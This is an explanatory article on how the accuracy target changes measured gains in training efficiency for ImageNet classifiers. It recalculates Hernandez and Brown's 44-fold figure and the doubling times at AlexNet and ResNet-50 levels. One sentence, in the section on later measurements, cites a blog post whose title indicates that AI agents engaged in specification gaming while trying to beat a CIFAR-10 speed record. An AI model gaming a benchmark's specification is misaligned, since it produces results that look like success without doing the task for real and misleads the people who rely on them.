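# How the Accuracy Target Changes Measured Efficiency Gains in Image Classification

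## How is an efficiency gain in image classification measured?

Image classification is the task of sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories, such as strawberries or a particular breed of dog. Since about 2012, nearly all the leading systems have been neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure tunes on labelled images. Training takes a lot of computation, and researchers have since found networks and training methods that reach the same accuracy with much less. They often state this progress as a multiplier. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a network to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Any such multiplier depends on an accuracy target, the test accuracy that researchers hold fixed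 while they compare how much computation two methods need.

### ImageNet and its accuracy scores

The usual test is ImageNet-1k, the dataset of an annual contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that from 2012 on the dataset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. Some classes differ only slightly, since 120 of them are breeds of dog. The labels are fairly accurate, as a manual check of 1,500 test images found five errors.

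Each image has a single label, even when it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine from the image which of the two was labelled. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the program's first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the first guess is right. Many papers instead report the error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy.

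No fixed rule converts top-1 accuracy into top-5 accuracy. *Models and pre-trained weights*, a catalogue of trained networks for the PyTorch software library, lists AlexNet at 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5 accuracy, a gap of more than 22 points. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy, a gap of less than 17 points.

Researchers mostly measure "test accuracy" on the validation images, because the organisers do not release the labels of the test images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), for instance, used the validation set as the test set in most of its experiments.

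AlexNet and ResNet-50 are the two reference models in this literature. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 contest with AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters and turned the field towards neural networks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. Its shortcuts add the input of a few layers to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

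Measured accuracy also depends on how the network is tested. A network can classify one central crop of each photograph, or it can average its predictions over ten different crops. With ten crops, He and colleagues measured 77.2% top-1 accuracy for ResNet-50. When they averaged over several image sizes as well, accuracy rose to 79.3%. This gain required no extra training, so a comparison at fixed accuracy has to use the same testing method for every network.

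### The fixed-accuracy procedure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), in one training run. It depends on how many operations the network needs per image and how many images it processes. Researchers count those images in epochs, where one epoch is a full pass through the training set. For example, He and colleagues trained for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each, or 120 epochs.

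The procedure begins with the choice of a target. Hernandez and Brown took 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of a modern re-implementation of AlexNet. They then trained a series of newer networks from scratch and noted the epoch in which each one first matched or beat AlexNet. What a network did after that point did not count. For a target *a*, the cost of a method is then

$$C(a) = E(a) \times N \times F$$

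where *E(a)* is the number of epochs until the network first reaches *a*, *N* the number of training images and *F* the FLOP per image. The efficiency multiplier is the old method's cost divided by the new one's:

$$M(a) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(a)}{C_{\text{new}}(a)}$$

AlexNet needed 90 epochs on 1.28 million images at 0.77 billion FLOP per image, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in total. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, reached the same accuracy in 4 epochs at 0.39 billion FLOP per image, or about 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Training compute fell by a factor of 44, mostly because the number of epochs fell by a factor of 22.5, while compute per image roughly halved.

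The formula includes *a* because *E(a)* differs for every target, for both the old network and the new one, and the two values need not grow in proportion as the target rises. If the old network never reaches *a*, its *E(a)* has no finite value and the multiplier does not exist.

Since *M(a)* is a ratio, multiplying both compute figures by the same factor doesn't change it. The formula above counts only the forward pass, in which the network processes an image and makes its guess. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the backward pass at twice the compute of the forward pass, which makes the total three times the forward pass alone. He and colleagues count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one FLOP, while others would count two. Including the backward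 pass or counting two FLOPs instead of one, for both networks, would leave the ratio at 44.

The absolute compute figures depend on the unit and on whether the backward pass is counted, so readers should take care when reusing the published values. Hernandez and Brown's table lists AlexNet's training compute as 266.1 "teraflop/s-days" and EfficientNet-b0's as 6.0. The formula gives those values only if the unit is 10¹⁵ FLOP and the total includes the backward pass. In true teraflop/s-days (the work of a machine that performs a trillion operations a second for a day), the AlexNet run took about 3.

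Some choices do not cancel, so the second digit of the multiplier of 44 means little. PyTorch's catalogue lists AlexNet at 0.71 billion FLOP per image instead of 0.77, which would lower the multiplier to 41. Epochs are also counted in whole numbers, which is imprecise for a network that needs only four. If EfficientNet-b0 had reached the target in three, the multiplier would have been 59.

The measured compute covers only the final training run. It leaves out failed attempts, the tuning of settings and, where a computer search designed the network, the search itself. Hernandez and Brown list this among the limitations of their method, and it affects their endpoint, EfficientNet, which came out of such a search. But the multiplier also leaves out the benefit of improvements that make networks easier to tune.

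Efficiency gains are measured in FLOP rather than dollars because the dollar cost of training depends on chip prices, cloud prices and how fully the hardware is used, as well as on the algorithm. In a public contest called DawnBench, the cost of training a classifier to 92.9% top-5 accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, and only part of that drop reflects better algorithms. The measurement also needs a rule about training data, since extra images can raise accuracy in ways that a FLOP count for the ImageNet run does not measure. When OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did their study, announced that it would publicly track efficiency records, it allowed only ImageNet as a source of training data but permitted automatic alterations of the images.

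Researchers also compare methods starting from a given amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, defines a function *f(C)* such that the new method with compute *C/f(C)* performs as well as the old method with compute *C*. If *C* is the compute the old method needs to reach accuracy *a*, then *f(C)* equals *M(a)*. As long as more compute brings more accuracy, choosing an accuracy target is therefore equivalent to choosing an amount of compute for the old method, and either choice gives the efficiency gain at one point on a curve.

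### From multipliers to doubling times

A multiplier of 44 over seven years is hard to set beside one of 10 over four, so researchers convert both into a doubling time, the time in which the multiplier doubles. It is also the time in which the compute needed for the target halves. If *t* is the number of months between the two methods, then

$$T = \frac{t}{\log_2 M}$$

The base-2 logarithm of 44 is 5.46, so the multiplier doubled about five and a half times. Over seven years, or 84 months, that is one doubling every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown published a slightly longer doubling time of 16 months, which would give a multiplier of 38 after seven years, not 44. Their paper is also inconsistent about the period, with seven years in the text and six in a summary table. Six years would give a doubling time of 13 months. Expressed as annual growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, a 16-month doubling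 time is an improvement of about 68% a year.

The doubling-time calculation uses only the two endpoints and spreads the gain evenly between them, so a single large jump in 2017 would give the same result as steady progress.

Doubling time shrinks differences between multipliers because it depends on the multiplier's logarithm. Suppose another target gave a multiplier of 440 over the same seven years, ten times the published 44. The doubling time would fall from 15.4 months to 9.6, far less than a tenfold change. For the doubling time to be ten times shorter, the multiplier would have to be 44 to the tenth power, or about 3 × 10¹⁶. Over a period this long, saying that the choice of target matters by a factor of ten is therefore a much stronger claim about doubling times than about multipliers.

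### Two meanings of "AlexNet-level"

Hernandez and Brown define the AlexNet level as 79.1% top-5 accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same phrase for a top-1 accuracy of about 63%, or an error rate of 36.7%. (One passage of their paper mistakenly gives 36.7 as the accuracy.) Hernandez and Brown's target is easier to reach, even though its number is higher. The network in PyTorch's catalogue with 79.1% top-5 accuracy has a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%, nearly seven points below 63.3%.

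The error rate of 36.7% comes from the original AlexNet paper of 2012, in which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton averaged the predictions of seven networks. They had first trained two of the seven on a much larger release of ImageNet, with about 15 million images. A single network had an error rate of 40.7%.

| AlexNet configuration | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one crop (PyTorch) | 56.5% | 79.1% |
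| One network, ten crops (2012 paper) | 59.3% | 81.8% |
| Average of five networks (2012 paper) | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Average of seven networks, two with extra training data (2012 paper) | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The 63.3% accuracy came from seven networks, which take at least seven times as much compute to train as one, even before counting the extra images. A single AlexNet did not reach 63.3% in the 2012 paper's results. Setting the target at 63.3% and using the compute of a single AlexNet as the baseline therefore combines the accuracy of one system with the training compute of another.

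### Retraining or fitting

There are two main ways to obtain the compute figures that go into *M(a)*. One is to retrain the old and new networks under common conditions and measure how much compute each needs to reach the target. Hernandez and Brown did this with open-source versions of well-known networks, mostly at their suggested settings. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar for language models, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed validation threshold. Retraining has the advantage that every figure is observed, on the same data and with the same test. But an old network retrained in modern code differs slightly from the original. Hernandez and Brown believe that their AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original did, which would make the old method appear to need less compute than it did. Retraining also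 can only compare methods at an accuracy that both reach.

The alternative is to work from published results instead of training networks. Erdil and Besiroglu collected the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year of many ImageNet models, and fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from the other three. The fitted model can be used to estimate how much compute a given accuracy would have taken in any year, even an accuracy that no early network reached, but Erdil and Besiroglu warn against trusting it far outside the range of its data. The inputs are also less certain, because most papers do not report their training compute. It has to be estimated from the network's design and the number of epochs, or from the hours the chips ran and a guess at their utilization (often 30%).

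A simpler method uses published results without fitting a curve at the last step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which covers recent AI models more broadly, groups models of similar capability and looks in each group for those that used less compute than any before them. This checks the paper's main, model-based estimate.

The two image-classification studies also differ in which results they include. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude re-implementations, whose reported accuracy they consider unreliable, and networks designed by automated search. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain uses both, comparing a re-implemented AlexNet with EfficientNet, a network designed by automated search.

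## What was found at AlexNet-level accuracy?

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 newer networks and found that efficiency rose 44-fold from 2012 to 2019. Their study is still the standard measurement at this accuracy level. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of computation per dollar every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over those seven years.

### How the study worked

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez said he had run the experiments himself. Most of the open-source networks came from PyTorch's example code, while MobileNet and ShuffleNet came from other public implementations. Every network except EfficientNet was trained for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images.

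They did little tuning. They mainly checked the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and usually starts high and falls during training. On ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they tried three starting rates and three amounts of total decay, and PyTorch's suggested values did best.

The original AlexNet code could not be used because Google, which had bought the company that owned it, did not release it until March 2025 (Computer History Museum, *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*, 2025). Versions that circulated earlier were recreated from the 2012 paper (eWeek, *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*).

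Some of the retrained networks fell short of their published accuracy. ResNet-50 came within 0.1 points of PyTorch's top-5 figure, but ShuffleNet v1 reached 64.6% top-1 accuracy against 67.6% in its original paper, and MobileNet v2 reached 68.5% against 72.0%. A network that trains poorly probably reaches the AlexNet level later, so these shortfalls more likely lowered the measured gains than raised them.

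### The record holders

Five of the newer networks set a record for the lowest training compute needed to reach the target accuracy. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public table of efficiency records, provides the dates below ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art"). The efficiency multiplier is the product of the two columns of gains, apart from rounding.

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOP per epoch | Efficiency multiplier |
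|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Some records came from training for fewer epochs, and others from using fewer operations per image. GoogLeNet needs 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it reached the target in 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet v1, which was designed to run on phones, needs about a fourteenth as many operations per image as GoogLeNet. It took three times as many epochs but still used much less compute in total. EfficientNet-b0 needs almost three times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2, but it took a fifth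 as many epochs.

The gain took seven years, since AlexNet and EfficientNet are almost exactly 84 months apart, though the paper gives both six years and seven. Progress was uneven. GoogLeNet held the record for 31 months, and then three networks beat it in a span of 15 months. In March 2017, a comparison of the same networks would have shown a gain of 4.3 times and a doubling time of about 27 months. Four months later, after MobileNet and ShuffleNet, the doubling time would have been 14 months. It then settled near the published 16 months, whether or not EfficientNet is included. Other networks may have held the record in between, since *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's announcement of the study, says that the study probably missed some records.

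Hernandez and Brown credit five ideas for the gains, though they ran only a few experiments to separate them:

- Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections inside a network. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, so Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least GoogLeNet's factor of 4.3.
- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network during training, and residual connections are the shortcuts that ResNet introduced. Together they get the remaining factor of 5.8 in ShuffleNet v2's gain of 25.
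- Architecture search, in which a computer program looks for a good network design, gets most of the credit for EfficientNet's further factor of 1.8.
- The fifth idea is to choose a network size that suits the target.

This breakdown is rough. The inventors of batch normalisation had reported that it alone cut the operations needed to match an earlier network, Inception, by a factor of 14, which is more than the factor of 5.8 that this breakdown leaves for batch normalisation and residual connections together. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they have different starting points and accuracy targets, but a gain measured in one comparison can't be assumed to hold in another. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it did not learn at all.

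### Better networks with smaller gains

Ten of the 15 newer networks never held the record for the least training compute needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy. Some of them are much more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, but they needed almost as much compute as AlexNet to reach its accuracy, or more.

| Network | Epochs to target | Billion FLOP per image | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier |
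|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 367.7 | 0.72 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 7 | 11.46 | 308.0 | 0.86 |
| AlexNet (for comparison) | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 118.6 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 9 | 3.43 | 118.5 | 2.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 7 | 4.29 | 115.3 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 1.70 | 97.9 | 2.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 2.70 | 82.9 | 3.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 53 | 0.36 | 73.1 | 3.6 |
| MobileNet v2 | 16 | 0.33 | 20.2 | 13 |
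| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5×) | 13 | 0.31 | 15.4 | 17 |

The compute column gives the published numbers in 10¹⁵ FLOP, the unit that fits their formula. OpenAI's record table, which lists AlexNet at 3.1 true teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet-b0 at 0.069, supports this choice of unit. OpenAI's earlier analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, put AlexNet's training at 470 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, mainly because it counted each multiplication and the addition after it as two operations.

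VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It took 12 epochs, but each epoch used ten times as much compute as one of AlexNet's. Over the full 90 epochs, it reached 86.8% top-5 accuracy, almost eight points above AlexNet. Wide ResNet-50 matched AlexNet's accuracy in only 7 epochs, but used 15 times as much compute per image.

Fully trained, ResNet-50 reached 92.8% top-5 accuracy in this study, making about a third as many errors as AlexNet. At AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, however, it reduced compute by a factor of only 2.2, half the factor for the older GoogLeNet. Most of its 50 layers are unnecessary for that target, and the smaller ResNet-18 reached it with less compute.

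A model that needs few operations per image can still take many epochs to reach the target accuracy. SqueezeNet needs fewer than half as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it took 53 epochs to reach the target, and its accuracy levelled off barely above it, at 80.6%. MobileNet v2 needs about as many operations per image as SqueezeNet but reached the target in 16 epochs.

The 44-fold efficiency gain is based on the method known in 2019 to reach AlexNet-level accuracy with the least compute. It is the right measure of what had become possible, but it doesn't mean that a typical network of the late 2010s was 44 times as efficient as AlexNet. The median gain among the 15 newer networks is 3.6-fold.

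### How firm is the figure of 44?

Small changes in the procedure, such as how long AlexNet is trained, can change the measured efficiency gain substantially. Hernandez and Brown kept the schedule of the 2012 paper, which divides AlexNet's learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. AlexNet had reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy after 62 epochs, just past the second cut. The remaining 28 epochs used almost a third of its training compute and added only 0.3 percentage points.

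Hernandez and Brown calculate in a footnote that if AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 epochs, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, with no change to the newer networks. This assumes that EfficientNet-b0 would still have needed four epochs to reach the slightly lower target. If three had been enough, the gain would have been about 41-fold. Either way, setting the target at the accuracy the old network reached at the end of its training counts its least productive epochs, while the newer networks pass that accuracy early in their training, when they are still improving fast.

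The learning-rate schedule of the newer networks had an even larger effect. In the first version of the experiments, many of them reached AlexNet-level accuracy at epoch 31, right after the first tenfold cut in the learning rate. While the rate is high, the parameters change too much at each step to settle, and accuracy jumps when the rate drops. Hernandez and Brown therefore replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. If ResNet-50 was one of the networks that needed 31 epochs, it would have used 1.7 times as much compute as AlexNet under the old schedule, instead of 2.2 times less.

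Even the smooth schedule was meant for a run of 90 epochs, so the learning rate was still high when most networks passed the target. In *Budgeted Training*, Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019) fitted the schedule to the length of the run by fixing the number of epochs in advance and lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. In five epochs, ResNet-18 reached 57.3% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet with this schedule, compared with 51.9% with stepwise cuts compressed into the same number of epochs. With 100 epochs, both schedules reached 69.3%.

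PyTorch's AlexNet has a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%. Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 passed that in 5 epochs, whereas Hernandez and Brown's needed 15. Li and colleagues did not report top-5 accuracy, but their ResNet-18 probably also reached the 79.1% top-5 target. If it did, ResNet-18's efficiency multiplier rises from 2.7 to about 8, with no change to the network.

The headline figure comes from EfficientNet-b0, which is also the least certain entry. Hernandez and Brown did not train this network themselves. Mingxing Tan, one of its designers, sent them figures from its learning curve and ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from a low value. The warm-up lasted one epoch instead of the usual five, which would have exceeded the four epochs the network took to reach the target. EfficientNet-b0 therefore received some tuning for early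 learning from someone who knew it well. Among the networks Hernandez and Brown trained themselves, ShuffleNet v2 had the largest efficiency gain, a factor of 25.

Counting in whole epochs adds further uncertainty. EfficientNet-b0 may have passed the target partway through its fourth epoch, so rounding up to four can only overstate the compute it needed. An exact count for that run would give a multiplier between 44 and 59. A repeat with different random starting values could take an epoch more or less, and the multiplier would be about 35 with five epochs or 59 with three.

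These alternatives affect the doubling time less than the multiplier. Over 84 months, a multiplier of 30 corresponds to a doubling every 17 months, and a multiplier of 59 to a doubling every 14 months. The evidence supports a doubling time of somewhat over a year much better than it supports a multiplier of 44.

### Is 44 an underestimate?

Hernandez and Brown think the true gain was larger. Their best argument is that only AlexNet's creators had optimised for AlexNet-level accuracy. Researchers tune newer networks for the accuracy they reach at the end of training, so they give little attention to the early epochs, which decide this comparison. The ResNet-18 result of Li and colleagues supports this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hernandez said that nobody, himself included, had tried to minimise the compute needed for this target. He saw an advantage in that, since people have no reason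 to game a number they aren't trying to improve.

Hernandez and Brown also say they left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips. Both make training faster and cheaper but don't change the number of operations, so a multiplier defined in FLOP should not include them. The re-implemented AlexNet's better starting values are more relevant. The comparison also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own gains over earlier methods.

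In the interview, Hernandez agreed that the 25-fold gain up to 2018 was "more like a floor", and added that AI researchers he had talked to expected something closer to 10. A gain of 25 or even 44 is a reasonable floor for what careful tuning could achieve at this target. It is less secure as a floor for the measured ratio, because the footnote's 30 is an equally defensible reading of the same AlexNet run.

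Hernandez repeated his view three years later in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), saying that more recent work had shown his 16-month doubling time to be an underestimate of progress, with the newer figure perhaps 9 or 12 months. The nine-month figure matches the estimate of Erdil and Besiroglu, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months. Sixteen months lies well inside that range, so their result is compatible with faster progress but does not show that the older measurement underestimated it.

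### The record table and later measurements

OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* covered two accuracy levels for ImageNet and two quality levels for machine translation. It was meant to grow through outside contributions, and anyone could propose an entry by editing the table and adding the supporting calculations.

OpenAI created the repository on 13 April 2020 and last changed it seven weeks later, on 1 June. Its AlexNet-level list has the same six networks as the study and ends with EfficientNet in May 2019. The folder for supporting calculations contains only a placeholder file.

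There appears to be no newer measurement at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, so publications that need a figure for image classification still cite the older ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes the 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019, and *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the 16-month doubling time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes its ImageNet rate from Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 paper.

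Lack of computing power can't be why the ImageNet series stops in 2019. By OpenAI's figure of 0.069 teraflop/s-days, a machine that performs a trillion operations a second could do the arithmetic of EfficientNet-b0's training run in under two hours. Interest has moved to other tests. The closest thing to a record table that is still updated is a contest on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, in which entrants train a network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single A100 chip. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to have AI agents beat the record. The contest holds accuracy fixed, as Hernandez and Brown did, but it measures time on one type of chip rather than the number of operations, so its results cannot extend the ImageNet series.

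## Do the gains look the same at ResNet-50-level accuracy and above?

Hernandez and Brown repeated their comparison at a higher accuracy target, 92.9% top-5, and reported a doubling time of 17 months, almost the same as the 16 months at AlexNet level. Their figures for the higher target contradict each other, but a recalculation still gives a doubling time close to the AlexNet-level one. Above ResNet-50 level, there are only scattered comparisons between individual networks. Their ratios show no clear trend when the older network differs between targets. When researchers compare the same two families of networks at several of these targets, the newer family's advantage mostly grows with accuracy.

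### The check at 92.9% top-5

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate of progress might depend heavily on their chosen accuracy level, so they made what they call a shallow investigation of a second level, the accuracy of PyTorch's ResNet-50. The newer network was EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of EfficientNet-b0, which holds the AlexNet-level record. Mingxing Tan told them that it reached the target in 71 epochs, again with a shortened warm-up. They reported a 10-fold efficiency gain over four years. They were surprised that the doubling time was so close to the one at the AlexNet level, but added that the rate might still depend on the accuracy level.

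This result involves only two networks, whereas the AlexNet-level comparison has 16. None of the four networks that held the AlexNet-level record between AlexNet and EfficientNet reaches 92.9%, so the ResNet-50-level figure has no intermediate points. GoogLeNet ended at 88.0% top-5 accuracy in Hernandez and Brown's runs, and the MobileNets and ShuffleNets ended at 64.6% to 71.0% top-1, well below ResNet-50's 76.1%.

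Larger versions of those small networks might have filled the gap. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) made MobileNet v2 four times deeper and got 76.8% top-1 accuracy with 1.2 billion FLOP per image, less than a third of what ResNet-50 needs. MobileNet v2 dates from 2018, so a larger version could have broken the record at this accuracy level before EfficientNet appeared. Nobody seems to have measured how many epochs such a network takes to reach the target.

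In some ways this measurement is more reliable than the one at AlexNet level, because neither counting in whole epochs nor a warm-up four epochs shorter matters much when the total is 71. But the baseline is less reliable, because ResNet-50 reaches 92.9% only at the end of its training, and in Hernandez and Brown's own run it stopped at 92.8%. Its epoch count is therefore the length of a standard training run, not the point at which it passed the target on the way to a higher accuracy.

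When the target is this close to a network's final accuracy, chance also affects whether a run reaches it. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) reran several entries from the DAWNBench contest, whose ImageNet target was 93% top-5 accuracy. One ResNet-50 entry reached the target in 80% of its runs on a single server and 60% on four servers. The other runs used the same network and settings but missed the target, so their compute to reach it has no finite value.

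The number of images per training step also affects how much compute a model needs to reach a target. In MLPerf, a related contest with a target of 74.9% top-1, a ResNet needed 63 epochs with about 4,000 images per step and 82 epochs with about 16,000, which is 30% more training compute for the same accuracy. Entrants accepted this because larger steps let them spread the work over more chips. DawnBench's best ImageNet training time fell from under 30 minutes to under 3 minutes within a year, but better algorithms were only part of the reason, as with the fall in its training costs.

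### Why 10-fold and 17 months do not fit together

A 10-fold gain is 3.3 doublings, which over four years means one doubling every 14.4 months, not every 17. The actual interval was also shorter than four years. The ResNet paper appeared on 10 December 2015 and the EfficientNet paper on 28 May 2019, 41.6 months later. Hernandez and Brown use three and a half years for this interval in another calculation. A 10-fold gain in 41.6 months means a doubling time of 12.5 months.

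A 17-month doubling time over four years corresponds to a 7-fold gain, and the fixed-accuracy formula gives exactly that. Hernandez and Brown's ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs at 3.86 billion FLOP per image, and Tan and Le give 0.70 billion for EfficientNet-b1:

$$M = \frac{90 \times 3.86}{71 \times 0.70} = 7.0$$

The published multiplier of 10 may instead come from the original ResNet training run. Kaiming He and colleagues trained for up to 120 epochs, which raises the multiplier to 9.3. Tan and Le count 4.1 billion FLOP per image for ResNet-50, and using that figure makes the multiplier 9.9.

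OpenAI's public record table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1. That is a ratio of 23, but the same rows give the reduction as 10-fold. The EfficientNet-b1 entry apparently counts only forward passes, while the ResNet-50 entry also counts backward passes. For EfficientNet-b1, 71 epochs come to 0.74 teraflop/s-days with forward passes alone and 2.2 with backward passes included. For ResNet-50, 90 epochs come to about 5 with forward passes alone and 15 or 16 with backward passes included, depending on the FLOP per image. Tripling the EfficientNet-b1 entry to include backward passes lowers the ratio to 7.6.

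| Basis of the calculation | Efficiency multiplier | Doubling time over 48 months | Doubling time over 41.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with 90 epochs, 3.86 billion FLOP per image | 7.0 | 17.1 months | 14.8 months |
| Record table, with backward passes in both entries | 7.6 | 16.4 months | 14.3 months |
| ResNet-50 with 120 epochs, 3.86 billion FLOP per image | 9.3 | 14.9 months | 12.9 months |
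| ResNet-50 with 120 epochs, 4.1 billion FLOP per image | 9.9 | 14.5 months | 12.6 months |
| Published multiplier | 10 | 14.4 months | 12.5 months |
| Record table as published | 23 | 10.7 months | 9.2 months |

The 7-fold gain has the best support because the target is the accuracy of PyTorch's ResNet-50, and Hernandez and Brown's runs with PyTorch's settings lasted 90 epochs. The 120-epoch run comes from the original paper. With the correct interval, a 7-fold gain means a doubling time of about 15 months. The AlexNet-level gain, 44-fold over 84 months, means a doubling time of 15.4 months. These figures support Hernandez and Brown's conclusion that the two rates are close better than their published numbers do. OpenAI's announcement of the study repeated the 17 months without the multiplier, so its readers could not notice the mismatch.

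### The same period and the same networks

The two doubling times cover different periods because the AlexNet-level series starts three and a half years earlier. In December 2015, GoogLeNet held the AlexNet-level record, and EfficientNet-b0 later needed about a tenth of its compute. Over the 41.6 months from December 2015, the compute requirement fell about 10-fold at AlexNet level and 7-fold at ResNet-50 level, with doubling times of 12 and 15 months. This difference is too small to mean much, since the AlexNet-level gain would have been about 8-fold if EfficientNet-b0 had taken five epochs instead of four.

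The gain differs more between the two targets when ResNet-50 is the old network at both. EfficientNet needed 20 times less compute than ResNet-50 to reach AlexNet-level accuracy, but only 7 times less to reach ResNet-50-level accuracy. The gain shrank for two reasons. EfficientNet needed half as many epochs as ResNet-50 at the lower target, but 71 compared with 90 at the higher one. The higher target also required a larger network, EfficientNet-b1, which uses 1.8 times as many FLOP per image as the EfficientNet-b0 used at the lower target.

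Most of this drop from 20 to 7 occurs because ResNet-50 is oversized for the lower target. Hernandez and Brown also tested a smaller ResNet with fewer, narrower layers and smaller images, which reached AlexNet-level accuracy with 2.1 times less compute than ResNet-50. Against that network, EfficientNet-b0's advantage would be about 9-fold, not far from the 7-fold gain at the higher target.

### Gains in running the networks

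Hernandez and Brown also looked at inference, which means running a trained network on new images. Inference compute is measured in FLOP per image, so it doesn't depend on the number of training epochs. At AlexNet-level accuracy, they found that a ShuffleNet cut inference compute 18-fold in five years, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. At ResNet-50-level accuracy, EfficientNet-b0 cut it 10-fold in three and a half years, a doubling every 13 months. Inference efficiency therefore also improved at similar rates at the two targets, though again each rate comes from only two networks.

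The inference and training comparisons use different networks. The ShuffleNets that set training records need only 5.5 times fewer FLOP per image than AlexNet, so the 18-fold inference gain must come from a smaller version, with about 0.04 billion FLOP per image. At ResNet-50 level, the inference figure uses EfficientNet-b0 and the training figure uses EfficientNet-b1. A smaller network needs less compute per image but may need more epochs. EfficientNet-b0 ends at 93.3% top-5 accuracy, which is above the target, but it would have to reach the target within 127 epochs to use less training compute than EfficientNet-b1.

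### From 76% to 84% top-1 accuracy

Tan and Le provide the widest set of comparisons above ResNet-50 level. They started from EfficientNet-B0 and increased its depth, width and input image size together, which they call compound scaling. The resulting networks range from B0, with 77.1% top-1 accuracy and 0.39 billion FLOP per image, to B7, with 84.3% and 37 billion. B7 is thus about seven points more accurate than B0 but uses about 95 times as many FLOP per image. They then grouped each network with older ones of similar accuracy.

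| EfficientNet | Top-1 accuracy | Older networks of similar accuracy | Their top-1 accuracy | FLOP per image relative to EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.1% | ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 | 76.0–76.2% | 8.9–11 |
| B1 | 79.1% | ResNet-152, DenseNet-264, Inception-v3, Xception | 77.8–79.0% | 8.1–16 |
| B2 | 80.1% | Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.0–80.1% | 13 |
| B3 | 81.6% | ResNeXt-101, PolyNet | 80.9–81.3% | 18–19 |
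| B4 | 82.9% | SENet, NASNet-A, AmoebaNet-A, PNASNet | 82.7–82.9% | 5.5–10 |
| B5 | 83.6% | AmoebaNet-C | 83.5% | 4.1 |

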